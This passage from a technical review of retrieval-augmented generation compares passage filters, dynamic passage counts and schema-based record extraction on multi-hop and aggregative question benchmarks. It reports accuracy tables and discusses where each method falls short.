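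Filtering can also make answers much worse. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) tested a filter that checks whether each passage on its own supports an answer to the question. One question was what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The passage about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple but doesn't mention her position. The position is in a passage about Temple, whose name isn't in the question. Neither passage is sufficient alone, so the filter tends to reject both.

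The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter reader on two sets of questions that require combining facts. "Evidence" is the share of supporting passages that reached the reader, and "correct" is the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Passages given to the reader | HotpotQA: evidence | HotpotQA: correct | MuSiQue: evidence | MuSiQue: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five retrieved | 92% | 47.0% | 74% | 20.9% |
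| Best two after reranking | 86% | 47.8% | 60% | 17.8% |
| Passages that pass the filter | 46% | 33.6% | 35% | 9.7% |
| Supporting passages only | 100% | 55.0% | 100% | 40.9% |

The last row shows that better selection would be valuable, but no practical method that Kumar tested was significantly better than passing on all five passages. The filter hurt larger readers more, probably because they could have used the evidence it discarded. On HotpotQA, the filter trailed the best practical method by 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter reader and by 19.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter reader.

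On MuSiQue, by contrast, *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that a relevance rating raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 11.6% to 24.0%. The test compared five passages chosen from a larger set with the first five in the dataset's order, whereas Kumar's filter reduced five passages that a retriever had already chosen to an average of 1.2. Kumar's judge also assessed sufficiency, which is a stricter test than relevance, and for an abstract question no passage is likely to be sufficient.

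The filter judges passages better when the question is broken into parts. For later steps of MuSiQue questions, Kumar found that it ranked the right passage above a distractor 55% of the time using the original question, which is close to guessing, and 84% of the time using the correct sub-question. The figure was 64% with sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the top passage. Kumar did not test whether using sub-questions improved the answers.

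Varying the number of passages is another way to limit distractors. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, one distractor lowered answer quality by more than 26% on questions that needed two facts, about twice the loss on questions that needed three or four.

The system in that study predicts from the question's wording whether answering it takes two, three or four passages. The table compares this approach's F1 on MuSiQue with that of using a fixed five passages.

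| Passages given to the reader | Dense retrieval | With a reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.221 | 0.260 |
| Top two to four, as predicted | 0.195 | 0.243 |
| Two to four that a language model picks from the five | 0.232 | 0.283 |

Cutting the list short lowered the score because some of the evidence ranked near the bottom. Even with the correct number of passages for every question, dense retrieval scored only 0.200. When the experimenters placed all the evidence at the top of the list, using the correct number scored 0.705, compared with 0.638 for a fixed five passages. On another dataset, MultiHop-RAG, the predicted number helped even without the language model's selection. This method would be harder to apply to abstract questions, because the number of passages such a question needs is rarely clear from its wording.

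Some filters limit how much evidence they can lose. *NeocorRAG* (2026) always keeps the highest-ranked documents and filters only the rest. This protects the obvious evidence, but a passage on a rare topic is likely to be among the rest. The method in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* stores the chunks it discards so that a later step can restore them. An agent that can search again also has a chance to recover missed evidence, as the agent with BM25 search did in the company archive.

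The financial system of Choe and colleagues also has a passage filter, which mainly helped by shortening the prompt. Removing it left accuracy at about 42%. Without the filter, the search found 50.2% of the relevant pages instead of 45.4%, but only 8.4% of the pages it passed on were relevant, down from 21.8%.

### Extracting records from every document

A system can answer a question such as which hotel has the most reviews by querying a table instead of choosing passages. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* assumes that all the documents describe the same kind of thing. A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a schema, a list of attributes such as city, rating and number of reviews. It then reads every document and fills in one table row for each. When a question arrives, the model translates it into a database query that checks every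 row.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "complete schema" contains every attribute the questions require and took a few hours to prepare by hand.

| Documents | Dense retrieval | Proposed schema | Complete schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 generated hotel pages | 33.1 | 51.8 | 89.9 |
| 22 Wikipedia pages on football World Cups | 67.6 | 76.9 | 85.6 |
| 360 company filings | 59.8 | 23.4 | 72.5 |

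The World Cup results are weak evidence about retrieval, because a model scored 71.2 without any documents. On the company filings, the proposed schema did far worse than dense retrieval. Its description of capital expenditure did not specify a unit, so the table recorded both one million and one billion as 1. A database query over such a table returns a precise but wrong answer. A question about an attribute missing from the schema cannot be answered from the table, although a variant of the system uses the table only to select documents and then searches their text.

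*Scalable RAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works without a schema fixed in advance. The agent starts with the whole corpus as one named set and splits it with text patterns, for example into pages that mention an airport shuttle and pages that do not. It can combine these sets, extract a number or date from each document in a set, and have the software calculate a total or maximum. Later steps can reuse any of the sets. On 50 hotel pages, the agent scored 71.7, and Structured RAG with a proposed schema scored 35.5. Without the stored sets, the agent scored 38.4.

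The lead was smaller on the 350 hotel pages, at 56.0 to 46.6, and the margins of error overlap. A version with a light word index scored 62.4. Structured RAG with a complete schema scored well above both, at 89.9, although a different judge model graded it.

The calculations are exact, but the set of documents they use may be wrong. A pattern that matches "airport shuttle" misses a page that offers "free transfers to the terminal". To help the agent notice such errors, the software reports how many excluded documents still contain the question's main term and shows excerpts from both included and excluded documents. Neither check would catch a page with entirely different wording.

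The indexed version also scaled well. With 1 million documents, it scored 84.5 and took 14 seconds per question, while a search agent without stored sets scored 80.0 and took 213 seconds. With 5 million documents, the indexed version scored 81.5. However, the test's 100 questions combine a few facts from Wikipedia, so they do not show whether the agent can still count or total correctly in a corpus of that size.

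### How far the tests cover abstract questions

The experiments on relevance ratings, sufficiency and the number of passages all used questions with short factual answers, and the financial system's answers were mostly single numbers. Both Structured RAG and Hasson and colleagues tested questions that draw on many documents, but the answer is usually one value, and a database can calculate it only if every document records the same attributes. A database could suit an enumeration question, such as which program-repair methods use a copy mechanism, but a summary of one paper's contributions does not fit into predefined columns.

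PluriHopRAG comes closest to testing abstract questions, because its answers contain many separate statements and its score penalises omissions. It also did well on Loong, whose questions combine evidence from research papers, financial reports or legal documents. With GPT-4o, it scored 68.5 out of 100, compared with 51.7 for the model given the full documents and 45.1 for standard RAG. Its score fell from 81.8 on the smallest collections (10,000 to 50,000 tokens) to 56.5 on the largest (200,000 to 250,000). Even these are smaller than the average cluster for summaries in ASTRA-QA, which has about 323,000 tokens.
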